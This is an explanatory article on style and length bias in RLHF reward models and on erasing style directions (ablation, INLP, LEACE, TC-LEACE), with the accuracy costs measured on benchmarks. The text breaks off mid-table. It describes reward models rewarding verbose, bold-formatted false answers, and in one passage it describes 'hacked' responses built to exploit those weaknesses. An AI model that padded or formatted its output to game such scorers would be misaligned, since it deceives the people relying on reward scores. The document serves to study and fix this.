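# Erasing style directions from reward models and what it costs in preference accuracy

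## How a reward model scores style, and what preference accuracy measures

A reward model is a language model that gives a response a single score, which should predict how much people would like that response compared with others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train a second language model to write responses that score highly. They also use the scores to filter training data and in best-of-N selection, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A flaw in the reward model therefore affects the data and responses selected with its scores and the models trained on them.

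Reward models have a well-documented flaw in that their scores change with stylistic features, such as length, bold type or bulleted lists, whether or not those features improve the response. In 2026 several research groups tried to remove this flaw from reward models that were already trained. They found a direction in the model's internal state that represents a stylistic feature, deleted it, and measured how accurately the edited model predicted preferences.

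### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs. An annotator, human or automated, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard way to learn from such pairs, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set out along with their benchmark, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

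P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the two responses tie and falls to 0.05 when the chosen one leads by 3.

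The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score means little on its own. The label records which response won, but not why. If longer responses win more often in the training data, the model can lower its loss by rewarding length, whatever made those responses better, or both.

The score itself comes from a very simple last step. A transformer reads the prompt and the response, and at the last token its final layer produces a vector, typically of some thousands of numbers, called the final hidden state, h. In an ordinary language model further layers would turn h into a prediction of the next word. Builders of reward models commonly replace them with a linear layer that outputs one number, the reward head:

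r = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. *HARVE* (2026), a method for editing reward heads, omits b. This doesn't affect comparisons between responses, because b cancels: r(A) − r(B) = w·(h(A) − h(B)). The ranking of two responses therefore depends on a single dot product, which makes the final hidden state a convenient place to intervene.

### Length bias and style bias

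Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, define length bias as the tendency of reward models to score longer responses higher even when they are no more informative or relevant. Style bias is the same tendency with other surface features. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, counted the characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages in a response, and measured how many of its words repeat the question.

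In their opening example, a reward model scores a false response above a correct one. The prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. Response A begins with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with key phrases in bold, and falsely explains that trees release a special "autumn hormone" that turns their leaves red and purple. Response B says in two plain sentences that plants stop producing chlorophyll as daylight decreases, so other pigments become visible. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, gave A −3.0312 and B −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 0.0156 corresponds to only a 50.4% chance that people prefer A, but best-of-N selection would still choose A over B because it keeps the response with the highest score.

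The effect can be larger than that. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave another reward model three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence, which described the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by just 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a trailing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

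Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored the responses in RewardBench 2, a benchmark described below, with five reward models and computed the rank correlation between score and length. It ranged from 0.267 for one of the strongest current models to 0.611 for an older one from 2023. These figures pool responses to different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may also be ones where answers tend to score well. The association was much weaker within a single prompt. Across 64 responses to each of 512 everyday instructions, the average within-prompt correlation ranged from −0.061 to +0.168 across models. The model with the −0.061 average had a pooled correlation of 0.369. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different responses and different correlation coefficients, but it shows that a pooled correlation is poor evidence of how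 a model will rank answers to the same prompt.

Kim and colleagues tested for length bias more directly by rewriting responses to change their length while keeping their meaning. They flagged a pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the model's ranking. With a 3-billion-parameter reference reward model, 47.43% of 49,861 pairs met that test. The preferred response was longer in every pair sampled, so the figure is not a rate for preference data in general.

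A few bad labels can teach a reward model to favour a formatting style. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a small number of false pairs to about 71,600 preference pairs. In the false pairs, a formatted response beat an unformatted one for no good reason. Pairs with bold type made up 0.7% of the training set and pairs with lists 1.4%. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the mixture favoured bold responses in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%, compared with 49.0% and 52.5% without the planted pairs. The formatting was deliberately made a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the labels without making a response better. In ordinary preference data, it is harder to tell whether a stylistic feature is a shortcut, because a longer answer, for example, may have won because it explained more.

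### A style as a direction in the hidden state

Erasing a style requires first finding where the final hidden state h represents it. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents a concept as a direction. In practice, the direction is a unit vector v for which v·h, the component of h along v, is higher for responses that have more of the concept. The direction is usually a weighted mixture of all the entries of h and need not line up with any single one.

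A difference of means is the simplest way to find such a direction. One collects hidden states from responses that have the feature and from responses that lack it, averages each group, subtracts one average from the other and rescales the result to length one:

v = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it) / (length of that difference)

Whatever the two groups share cancels in the subtraction, so the choice of groups determines what v represents. To find a length direction, Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model rewrite each one more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. The question and the correctness of the answer stayed the same, but the rewriting instruction asked for more explanation, thorough detail at each step and additional context. The direction may therefore represent added explanation as well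 as added words, and a reader who wanted the explanation would not count all of it as style.

*HARVE* builds its directions from a narrower set of response pairs. Each pair has a good response and a "hacked" one, which exploits some weakness of reward models. *HARVE* keeps only the pairs in which the model scored the hacked response higher, then averages the shift in h from good to hacked. Because the score is linear in h, moving h in the resulting direction must raise the score, whereas moving it in a length direction like the one Fein and colleagues used can raise or lower it.

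The reward head's weights w determine how much a style direction v affects the score. If the hidden state h moves a distance t along v, the score changes by t(w·v). When w is nearly perpendicular to v, the style barely affects the score, even if it is easy to read off the hidden state. The style direction can also overlap with directions that carry quality, which researchers call entanglement. Removing the style then removes some of the information about quality too.

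### Preference accuracy and three benchmarks

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a lead of 0.0156 counts the same as a lead of 10. Erasing a direction can therefore change every score in a benchmark with little effect on accuracy, provided that few pairs switch order.

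Accuracy also inherits the faults of the labels. Lambert and colleagues noted that on some older preference sets it has a ceiling of between 60 and 70%, because annotators disagree with one another. For RewardBench they therefore assembled 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a false statement. The pairs cover chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, which includes code and mathematics. Guessing gives 50%. (The overall score also includes older preference test sets, at half weight.)

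The pairs do not hold style constant. In one chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. Liu and colleagues objected that a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising a strong language model's style, without judging the content of the responses.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct response against three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and is scored differently. Its score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score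 is the unweighted average of the six domains.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because the chosen response has to win three comparisons at once. A model that won each comparison 90% of the time would get 73% of prompts right if the three were independent. A one-point drop on RewardBench 2 is therefore not equivalent to a one-point drop on a benchmark of pairs. Neither version of RewardBench systematically varies style against correctness.

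For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues collected a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both. The team then produced every response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

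| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy split, the correct response has more of the favoured style than the wrong one. In Normal, the two responses match in style. In Hard, the wrong response has more of the favoured style, so every Hard comparison is a style-conflict pair like the one about autumn leaves. A model that always gave the more elaborate response a higher score, regardless of content, would have an accuracy of 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. A model whose scores didn't depend on style would have about the same accuracy on all three.

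Real models fall in between. In 2024, the best reward model that Liu and colleagues tested scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. In 2026, Shinoda and colleagues tested a newer model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 92.8%, 79.7% and 52.4%. The newer model did better at every level, but the gap between its Easy and Hard scores was still 40 points.

In RM-Bench, right and wrong answers both appear in all three styles, so style alone barely predicts correctness. Even so, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on this benchmark for a standard Bradley–Terry model. The chosen examples in that model's training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), so a simple excess of long chosen examples cannot explain the correlation.

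The benchmark does not fully separate style from substance. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. In the chat domain, this shortened the correct responses from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which is too short to keep all the information.

### Two readings of a fall in accuracy

Suppose a reward model loses two percentage points of preference accuracy after researchers erase a length direction. This means more pairs went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In each pair that went wrong, the model had ranked the chosen response first only because of the erased component, since the rest of the score favoured the other response.

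Erasing the length direction could lower preference accuracy for either of two reasons. The erased component may have carried real information about quality. In that case, the longer responses were better because they covered more, the model represented this partly along the length direction, and the edit removed information the model needs. Alternatively, the component may have been a shortcut. The labels happened to favour longer responses, so the model scored those pairs correctly without evaluating their content, and the edit did not make it worse at evaluating quality.

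Both readings predict the same two-point fall, but they lead to opposite decisions about whether to use the edited model. A split such as RM-Bench Normal narrows the possibilities because its responses are matched in style, so a style shortcut can do little to raise accuracy. Ordinary preference pairs don't provide this check. Kim and colleagues point out that content and length tend to vary together in natural responses, so comparing those responses as they are cannot isolate the causal effect of length on the score.

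## Three ways to erase a direction: ablation, nullspace projection and LEACE

How much accuracy a reward model loses depends partly on the method used to erase the style. Direction ablation, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) can all work from the same labelled hidden states, but they delete different numbers of directions, and the same reward head can rank responses differently after each. INLP and LEACE come from research on fairness and interpretability, where the concept to erase was usually gender or part of speech. Most of the evidence on their side effects also comes from that research.

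### Direction ablation

Ablation takes a unit vector v, such as the difference-of-means direction for length, and subtracts from each hidden state its component along v:

h' = h − (v·h)v

After the subtraction, every response has a zero component along v, so long and short answers no longer differ in that direction. The subtraction doesn't change the components perpendicular to v.

At the final layer, editing the reward head has the same effect. Substituting h' into the score (and leaving out the constant b) gives

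w·h' = w·h − (w·v)(v·h) = [w − (w·v)v]·h

The vector in brackets is the old head minus its component along v. Changing w once is therefore enough to ablate a final-layer direction, without editing the hidden states or adding compute when the model runs. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *MidSteer* that engineers can also build such a projection into the weight matrices of some inner layers.

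The same algebra shows when a pair changes order. Let Δh = h(A) − h(B), and let the margin m = w·Δh be A's lead over B. After ablation the margin is

m' = m − (w·v)(v·Δh)

Suppose A leads B by 1.2, w·v is 0.8, and A lies 2 units further along v than B. The style contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to A's lead. Ablation removes that contribution, leaving a margin of 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so B now ranks first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability that people prefer A falls from 77% to 40%.

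When the reward model prefers response A to response B, ablation flips the preference if (w·v)(v·Δh) is greater than the margin m. Pairs with a small margin and a large difference in style are the most likely to flip. If the two responses have equal components along v, the margin doesn't change, and if A has less of the favoured style, ablation widens its lead. A flip raises preference accuracy if the annotator chose B and lowers it if the annotator chose A.

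### Linear guardedness

Ablation removes one direction, but other directions might carry the same style. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) defines precisely when no linear trace of a concept Z is left. Hidden states "linearly guard" Z if no linear predictor that uses them achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. For instance, if 30% of responses contain bullet points, the best constant guess is a 30% probability for every response, and a linear classifier that uses the guarded states can do no better.

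They proved that this condition holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, and with a convex loss, spreading the outputs around that average can't reduce the expected loss. The predictor therefore does no better on the real states than it would if every state sat at its group's mean. If the means are equal, it can't do better than giving the same output for every state. The means are equal exactly when every entry of h has zero covariance with Z.

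A single projection is enough for a binary concept. If v points along the difference between the two group means, ablating v makes the means equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method and called it mean projection. In the paper's tests on gender in word vectors, one mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 INLP projections.

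Length is harder to erase because it is a number rather than a yes-or-no label. Belrose and colleagues extend guardedness to numerical concepts when the loss is squared error. The direction to delete is then the covariance vector c = Cov(h, Z), which contains the covariance of each entry of h with length Z. The difference of means between long and short responses may point in a different direction, so a linear predictor may still be able to estimate the token count after ablating it.

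Guardedness is also a property of a whole dataset and may fail within parts of it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, gives the example of biographies that are guarded for gender overall, although a classifier can still recover gender among the nurses. In preference data, the corresponding groups are the responses to each prompt. The total covariance between h and length is the sum of the within-prompt and between-prompt covariances, so an eraser can bring the total to zero while leaving two nonzero terms that cancel. Length would then still affect the rankings, because a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. Fitting the eraser to differences between responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

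### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP finds its directions by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the style from the hidden states, and rescale its weight vector to length one. Call the result u₁.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along u₁, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states to obtain u₂, and subtract the component along u₂ as well.
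4. Continue until a newly trained classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class.

In practice, researchers set a tolerance for ending the loop. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) ran it until the last classifier came within one percentage point of majority-class accuracy on held-out data.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so for a binary style every round removes one more dimension. With a frozen reward head, the effect on a pair is the ablation formula summed over rounds:

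m' = m − (w·u₁)(u₁·Δh) − (w·u₂)(u₂·Δh) − …

One round of INLP is rarely enough because the classifier is often a support vector machine, which places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the two groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that the points near the boundary determine this gap, while points further away have little or no influence. The group means can therefore still differ after the projection, and the next classifier is fitted to the remaining difference. Each round leaves a weaker trace of the style, so later directions increasingly contain other information.

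Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on word vectors that leaned male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at the start and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. They then tested INLP on Bias in Bios, a collection of short web biographies labeled by profession and gender. Using 300 classifiers on hidden states from BERT, an early language model, INLP lowered accuracy at predicting profession from 80.9% to 75.2%.

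Some of INLP's effects are unrelated to the concept it removes. After INLP removed gender from word vectors, their correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues guarded gender with one mean projection instead, the correlation stayed at 0.373, and it rose as much as under INLP only once they added random projections. Removing extra directions happened to help there, but in a reward model it might equally remove quality signal, and the resulting loss of accuracy would look like an effect of removing style.

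### LEACE

Guardedness determines which direction an eraser has to delete, but leaves open how to adjust everything else. LEACE uses this freedom to make the smallest possible change, measured by the mean squared distance between the old and new states. Let μ be the mean hidden state, Σ the covariance matrix of h, and c the covariance vector defined above. The method has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). In the new coordinates every direction has variance one, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
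2. **Project.** The covariance vector has become Σ^(−1/2)c. Subtract from each whitened state its component along that vector.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back, which restores the original scale.

When Z is a single number, such as length, the steps combine into one line. Ordinary least-squares regression of Z on h has the weight vector Σ⁻¹c, so the best linear prediction of Z, with its mean subtracted, is ẑ = (Σ⁻¹c)·(h − μ). Its variance is c·(Σ⁻¹c), and LEACE becomes

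h' = h − c ẑ / Var(ẑ)

To see what this does under a frozen reward head, take the dot product with w. Since w·c is the covariance between w·h and Z, which is Cov(r, Z), the new score is

r' = r − [Cov(r, Z) / Var(ẑ)] ẑ

The fraction is the slope from regressing the score on the predicted length. (Cov(r, Z) equals Cov(r, ẑ) because the part of Z that ẑ misses is uncorrelated with every linear function of h.) LEACE therefore replaces each score with what is left after that regression. In an invented example, length is measured in hundreds of words, Cov(r, Z) is 0.6 and Var(ẑ) is 1.5. The slope is 0.4, so the edit subtracts 0.4 points per hundred predicted words. If A leads B by 1.0 and its predicted length is 300 words greater, its lead becomes 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2.

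The correction uses the length a linear model predicts from the hidden state, not the actual word count. Two responses with the same number of words can receive different corrections if their hidden states differ along Σ⁻¹c.

Ablation along c and LEACE move a hidden state along the same line but by different amounts. Ablation subtracts the whole component of h along c, including any part that reflects other features. LEACE subtracts an amount proportional to ẑ, which accounts for correlations among the entries of h. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that the two coincide for a binary concept when the hidden states have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, conditions that real hidden states rarely meet.

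### Frozen and refitted heads

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between ablation and LEACE. Suppose h has entries h₁ and h₂, each with mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.5. Length covaries with h₁ but not with h₂. Ablation sets h₁ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with 0.5h₂, the best linear prediction of h₁ from h₂.

| | Edited state | Score with frozen head w = (1, −0.3) |
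|---|---|---|
| **Ablation** | (0, h₂) | −0.3h₂ |
| **LEACE** | (0.5h₂, h₂) | 0.2h₂ |

Both edits erase length, but the two edited models rank every pair in opposite order. The disagreement would be far smaller in a real model with thousands of dimensions, but two valid erasers can still produce different accuracies when the head is frozen.

Refitting the head removes the disagreement, because both edited states contain a single usable number, h₂, which training can scale to best fit the labels. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves more generally that two projections that delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions after a refit, provided that the loss depends on the states only through their dot product with the weights, has a unique minimum and includes no regularisation. This holds because an invertible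 linear map connects the two sets of edited states, so any head for one set has an exact counterpart for the other.

The Bradley–Terry loss of a linear reward head depends only on w·Δh, so the theorem can apply to reward models, but its conditions are easy to violate. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, make the choice of eraser matter again. With fewer preference pairs than dimensions, a linear head can usually fit every label, so the loss has no unique minimum.

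Holstege and colleagues also measured the difference with frozen output layers. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that deletes the same subspace and is identical to mean projection for a binary concept. They used each method to remove gender stereotypes about professions from Llama models while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.71. This multiplier fell to 12.14 after LEACE and 5.90 after SAL, although both methods cut the effect of stereotypes by about the same amount. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 3.50 with SAL.

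In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested both kinds of head on Bias in Bios. They measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly predicted men's professions and how often it correctly predicted women's, combined across professions.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE, frozen head | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, refitted head | 78.1% | 0.158 |

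Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. The gap could widen again because LEACE had equalised the average states of men and women over the whole dataset, whereas the gap is measured between men and women within each profession.

Accuracy loss after erasure therefore means different things for frozen and refitted reward heads. With a frozen head, the loss shows how much the existing ranking relied on what the eraser removed, plus any damage because the old weights no longer suit the new states. Refitting repairs that damage, so the remaining loss reflects predictive information that no linear head can recover. But refitting uses the same preference labels that may have taught the model to rely on length. If traces of length survive within prompts, training can put weight on them again, so a full recovery of accuracy would be weak evidence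 that the length signal was unnecessary.

### Controls with random directions

Amnesic probing, developed by Elazar and colleagues, erases a property from a model's hidden states to test whether the model uses it. Because any edit to a network can lower its performance, whatever the edit removes, they added a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If the random deletion does as much harm as the targeted one, the experiment provides no evidence that the model used the property.

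Before any edit, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, took 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.92%, compared with 89.65% for the random control. Erasing the markers for where a phrase begins left accuracy at 94.21%, even though a linear classifier could detect those markers with 85.12% accuracy. A hidden state can therefore contain easily extracted information that doesn't affect the output, as when a style direction is perpendicular to the reward head.

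A later replication showed why the control matters most for INLP. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three grammatical properties and obtained these word-prediction accuracies:

| Property erased | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random control for mean projection |
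|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 86.82% | 93.98% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 70.96% | 93.85% |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 90.18% | 94.05% |

For the first two properties, random deletion did more harm than INLP. INLP used 779 and 765 projections for these properties, and BERT's hidden state has only 768 dimensions, so deleting that many random directions removes almost all of it. Mean projection and LEACE needed 41 and 45 directions for the same properties. Both did clearly more harm than their random controls, which barely changed accuracy.

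A single random direction is a weak control. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that results varied so much between random draws that one draw could, by chance, make a relevant feature look irrelevant. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which added directions to hidden states instead of deleting them, a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at a higher one. Experiments on reward models should use many random directions and report the spread of their results.

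Even then, random directions are a weak baseline when the edit removes only one direction. A random unit vector typically overlaps with a d-dimensional reward head w by the length of w divided by √d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64 of the head's length, so ablating a random direction will usually change few rankings. Almost any direction derived from real text might change more. A stricter comparison would use directions for unrelated features along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along the style direction.

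Random controls also cannot distinguish information about quality from a shortcut. If ablating a length direction lowers accuracy and ablating random directions does not, the reward model relied on something along the length direction, but that could be either one.

### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Two groups can have equal means and still be distinguishable. If plain responses all sit at 0 along some direction, while half of the formatted ones sit at −1 and half at +1, both groups have a mean of 0. The states then linearly guard formatting, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word-vector experiment, a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%.

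A linear reward head can't use such information, because it computes only a weighted sum of the entries of h. If the final hidden states linearly guard length, then every linear reward head, frozen or refitted, produces scores with zero covariance with length over that dataset. A linear eraser is therefore enough to remove a linear association at this point in the network. The distribution of scores may still depend on style in other ways. For example, formatted responses could have the same average score as plain ones but a wider spread, and best-of-N selection would then pick them more often.

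The nonlinear information left after erasure matters more at earlier layers, because the attention and feed-forward layers that follow can turn the squared coordinate in the example into a linear feature that the reward head can use. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited states to the second, fits the next eraser to the states that arrive there, and continues through the last layer. The erasers are fitted in this order because each edit changes the states that later layers receive, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might miss part of the concept.

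Erasing a concept from every layer can do serious damage to a model that depends on it. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. Using SAL instead raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing by token frequency alone. They concluded that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. A crude eraser could likewise make style seem more important to a reward model's accuracy than it is.

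Nonlinear erasers are meant to remove every trace of a concept. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that this could not be done in general without damaging the representation, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) reports progress with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a hidden state and then reconstructs it. The encoder produces the erased state, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the original from this state and the concept label. Since the label supplies the concept, the erased state needs to hold only the rest. A second term in the loss penalises any statistical dependence between the erased state and the concept, including nonlinear dependence.

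They tested it on Bias in Bios with frozen hidden states from four language models. For each model, they trained new classifiers to recover gender and profession from the erased states, and compared the results with those of Obliviator, the best earlier nonlinear method. The closer gender accuracy is to chance, around 56%, the more thorough the erasure.

| Hidden states from | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
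|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76.27% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the new method kept 13 points more profession accuracy than the version of Obliviator that trains with profession labels, although the new method used no such labels. LEACE kept 77 to 78% profession accuracy on BERT states in the 2023 experiment. The setups differ, but the comparison suggests that protecting against nonlinear classifiers now lowers profession accuracy by a few points more than protecting against linear ones.

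The extra work of using an encoder brings little benefit at the final layer of a reward model, because the head is linear. The original head was also not trained on the encoder's output coordinates, so a test with that head frozen would need another step. That step could be to decode every response with the same style label, which would return states in the original space with the style held constant.

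The method's guarantee assumes that the concept is statistically independent of all the information worth keeping, an assumption Simai and colleagues call idealised. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses. But when the concept and that information are dependent, no method can completely erase one and fully preserve the other. Length and quality are unlikely to be independent in preference data.

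## What erasure costs when style and quality are correlated

A linear eraser makes the average hidden state the same for every value of a style. If longer responses are also better on average, erasing length must also remove some of the difference in quality between long and short responses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, calculated this loss and proposed a way to avoid most of it. They studied image embeddings, the vectors a vision model computes from pictures, and did not test reward models.

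Their main example is a hospital that wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays. Outside researchers should be able to use them to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between a lung and the chest wall, but not to tell whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. He and colleagues measure the association between the task (pneumothorax) and the attribute to erase (the tube) by the difference between these two shares, β, which is about 0.77.

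### Why the two guarantees conflict

An eraser could aim for two kinds of linear guardedness. Global guardedness requires images with and without a tube to have the same average embedding. Within-class guardedness requires this separately among images that show pneumothorax and among those that don't. He et al. proved that if β is not zero, every linear score computed from an embedding that satisfies both has the same average for the two diagnoses.

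The proof takes a few lines. Suppose within-class guardedness holds. A linear score then has a single average, g₁, for images with pneumothorax, whether or not they show a tube, and a single average, g₀, for images without it. The average score over all images with a tube is 0.88g₁ + 0.12g₀, and over all images without one it is 0.11g₁ + 0.89g₀. The difference is

0.77(g₁ − g₀), or in general β(g₁ − g₀)

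Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average.

So if an eraser achieves global guardedness and the diagnosis stays linearly readable, the tube must also stay linearly readable within at least one diagnosis. A better linear eraser can't avoid this, and He and colleagues proved that a nonlinear one can't either. If an embedding is fully independent of the tube but still informative about the diagnosis, it must depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

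A small calculation shows what happens to the scores. Suppose a score originally averages 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube. The two tube groups then average 0.88 and 0.11. One way to equalise them is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77:

| Average score after global erasure | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| **No pneumothorax** | 0 | −0.77 |
| **Pneumothorax** | 1 | 0.23 |

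Each column now averages 0.11 over its own mix of patients. But a pneumothorax with a tube scores only slightly above a healthy lung without a tube, and within each diagnosis, a lower score indicates a tube.

### Predicting the loss

He et al. measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Like preference accuracy, it is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, but the pairs come from the whole dataset rather than from responses to one prompt.

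Let Δ be the distance between the average scores of the two diagnoses, measured in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, Δ is the same with and without a tube, and erasure changes nothing except the offset shown in the table, then the probability of ordering a pair correctly after erasure is:

- Φ(Δ/√2) if both images have a tube or neither does;
- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) if only the pneumothorax image has a tube;
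- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) if only the healthy image has a tube.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the score originally orders 90% of pairs correctly and β is 0.77, erasure lowers accuracy to 62% on pairs where only the patient with the pneumothorax has a tube, and raises it to 99% on pairs where only the healthy patient has one. The gain can't make up for the loss, because few healthy patients have tubes. Based on the counts in the hospital's collection, the first kind makes up about 39% of all pairs and the second less than 1%.

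Everything in the formula is measurable before erasure. Someone planning to erase an attribute can therefore estimate the cost first.

### Task-conditional LEACE

The covariance that LEACE removes has two sources. Images with a tube look different from other images with the same diagnosis, and they also show pneumothorax more often. The effect of that extra pneumothorax points along the direction that separates the diagnoses, so removing it damages the task. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) leaves it in place and removes only the differences within a diagnosis:

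1. Compute the covariance between the embedding and the tube label twice, once among images with pneumothorax and once among images without it.
2. Whiten the embeddings as LEACE does, using the mean and covariance of all the images.
3. Project out both covariance vectors and reverse the whitening.

Fitting the eraser requires diagnosis and tube labels for every training image, but the resulting fixed map can be applied to new images without labels. The edited embeddings still predict the tube, but on the fitting data their covariance with it is exactly what it would be if the diagnosis were the only link between embedding and tube. TC-LEACE can still make the diagnosis harder to predict when the directions it removes overlap with the one that separates the diagnoses.

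### Chest X-rays and faces

The X-ray test used 19,237 images from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In 3,196 of them experts had marked a pneumothorax, in 1,423 a chest tube, and in 1,253 both. He and colleagues trained new classifiers after each edit and tested them on other patients. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, they obtained these AUROCs:

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
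|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
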